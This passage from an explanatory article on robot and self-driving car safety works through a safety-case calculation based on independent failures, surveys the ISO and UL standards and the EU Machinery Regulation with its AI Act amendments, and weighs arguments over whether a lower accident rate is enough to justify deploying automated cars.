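For example, a developer might claim that its cars drive into unmapped closed lanes less than once in 100 million miles. Suppose the cars come across such a lane once every 10,000 miles, the network misses one in 100 of them, and a separate lidar check misses one in 100 as well. Multiplying the three figures gives

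0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^−8 per mile,

which is the claimed rate. By the rule of three, 300 passes in a row would support each of the one-in-100 figures. Testing the whole claim directly would take 300 million miles without an incident.

The saving again depends on the network and the lidar check failing independently. If the lidar check cannot detect a tenth of the closures that the network misses, the rate rises to about one in 9 million miles. A good safety case states this assumption so that a reviewer can ask for evidence. The developer could test the lidar check on just the closures that the network had missed, but finding 300 of those would take about 30,000 closures.

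After release, the developer can keep checking the assumptions in the safety case. If the cars meet unmapped closures every 1,000 miles instead of the assumed 10,000, the estimated risk is ten times too low, and the developer can find this out before anyone gets hurt. But a safety case cannot include a hazard that nobody has thought of, and the people who write one usually want to conclude that the robot is safe enough.

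### What standards and laws require

The car industry's ISO 26262 standard deals mainly with malfunctions, but a neural network can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. It requires developers to look for incomplete specifications and technical limitations, find the conditions in which these become dangerous, and keep reducing the number of unknown dangerous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains. Koopman and Widen object that the standard relies on developers being able to do this before release, which may be impossible if there is a heavy tail of rare hazards.

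UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case for the whole system and provides long lists of hazards to consider. Because much may still be uncertain at release, it also requires developers to track safety indicators and learn from experience on the road. Koopman and Widen point out that whoever writes a safety case has some freedom to decide what "safe" means.

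ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the approach of the two ISO standards to machine learning in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, the quality of its training data, evidence that the component meets the requirements, and monitoring after release. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must later renew, replace or withdraw.

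These documents are voluntary unless a government or customer requires them. Koopman and Widen observed in 2024 that American developers did not have to follow the industry's own safety standards to put cars on public roads.

Factory robots sold in Europe will have to comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive. Manufacturers must follow the directive until 19 January 2027 and the regulation from the next day, with no transition period, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

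A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that will need an independent assessment. Two of them involve safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". According to CEMA, manufacturers of such machines must also store data about the software's safety decisions and consider how the machine's behaviour may change after sale.

Lawyers and engineers may disagree about whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training. Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the network evolved during training. But the phrase more naturally describes software that keeps changing in use, and Intertek sells testing services, so it would gain from the broader reading. Even on that reading, the category covers only safety functions, so a network that chooses which box to lift would probably fall outside it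 if a separate system keeps the arm away from people.

A second EU law, the AI Act, would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, in July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, most of the AI Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machinery, and the European Commission must instead add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

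Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), written after the political agreement in May, expected the additional requirements by 2 August 2028, about a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation begins to apply. *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, notes that technical standards and national provisions will also have to fill in the details.

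### Is a lower accident rate enough?

In Robohub's *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* (2017), Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, compares two imaginary systems. The first makes decisions engineers can explain and has a safety incident every 100,000 miles. The second makes decisions they cannot explain, but has an incident only every 150,000 miles. Over 3 billion miles, the first would have 30,000 incidents and the second 20,000. Templeton thinks it would be "insane" to require the first by law, because more people would get hurt.

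He accepts that the explainable system might be easier to repair. Engineers could stop a particular error from recurring in the other system, but they could not be sure of removing similar ones. He still does not think an explanation justifies 10,000 extra incidents.

Other supporters of early deployment argue that a regulator who waits for better cars would have to justify the deaths that earlier deployment could have prevented. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, which popularised the idea of introducing automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so a 10% reduction across all driving would save about 4,000 lives a year.

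Koopman and Widen agree that automated cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but they do not think this is enough. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but the remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They quote the transport researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a car that saved 1,000 occupants but killed 100 more pedestrians. The pedestrians would bear an extra risk for other people's benefit, probably without agreeing to it.

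Their argument about negligence does not depend on any group becoming worse off. In court, a good record does not excuse a human driver who runs a red light and kills someone. Someone who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want to hold a computer driver to the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible. Otherwise, a company whose cars are safe on average would have little reason to fix a dangerous behavior, even if the fix were cheap.

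Comparing self-driving cars with the average car on the road can also make the software look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars that have 10% fewer deaths only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. These cars could still be more dangerous than the same cars driven by a person.

*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* proposes several minimum requirements instead of one score. The cars would have to be at least as safe as human drivers on average, obey traffic laws unless there is a good reason not to, and not put any identifiable group at substantially greater risk. Doing very well on one requirement could not make up for failing another.

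Applying this strictly could increase deaths. In Goodall's example, banning the car would protect 100 pedestrians but lead to the deaths of 1,000 occupants. Statistics for small groups are also unreliable. If regulators compared 100 groups using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, about five groups would seem to be at greater risk even if none were.

Templeton's argument is persuasive when regulators must choose between two complete systems that differ only in their accident rates. They usually have more options. They can require a repair or ban a car from one kind of road while letting it drive elsewhere, as California did with Waymo. The public can then keep most of the benefit of a lower accident rate while the company fixes the dangerous behaviour. The choice is much harder if the company cannot fix it and the cars cannot avoid the situations where it occurs.
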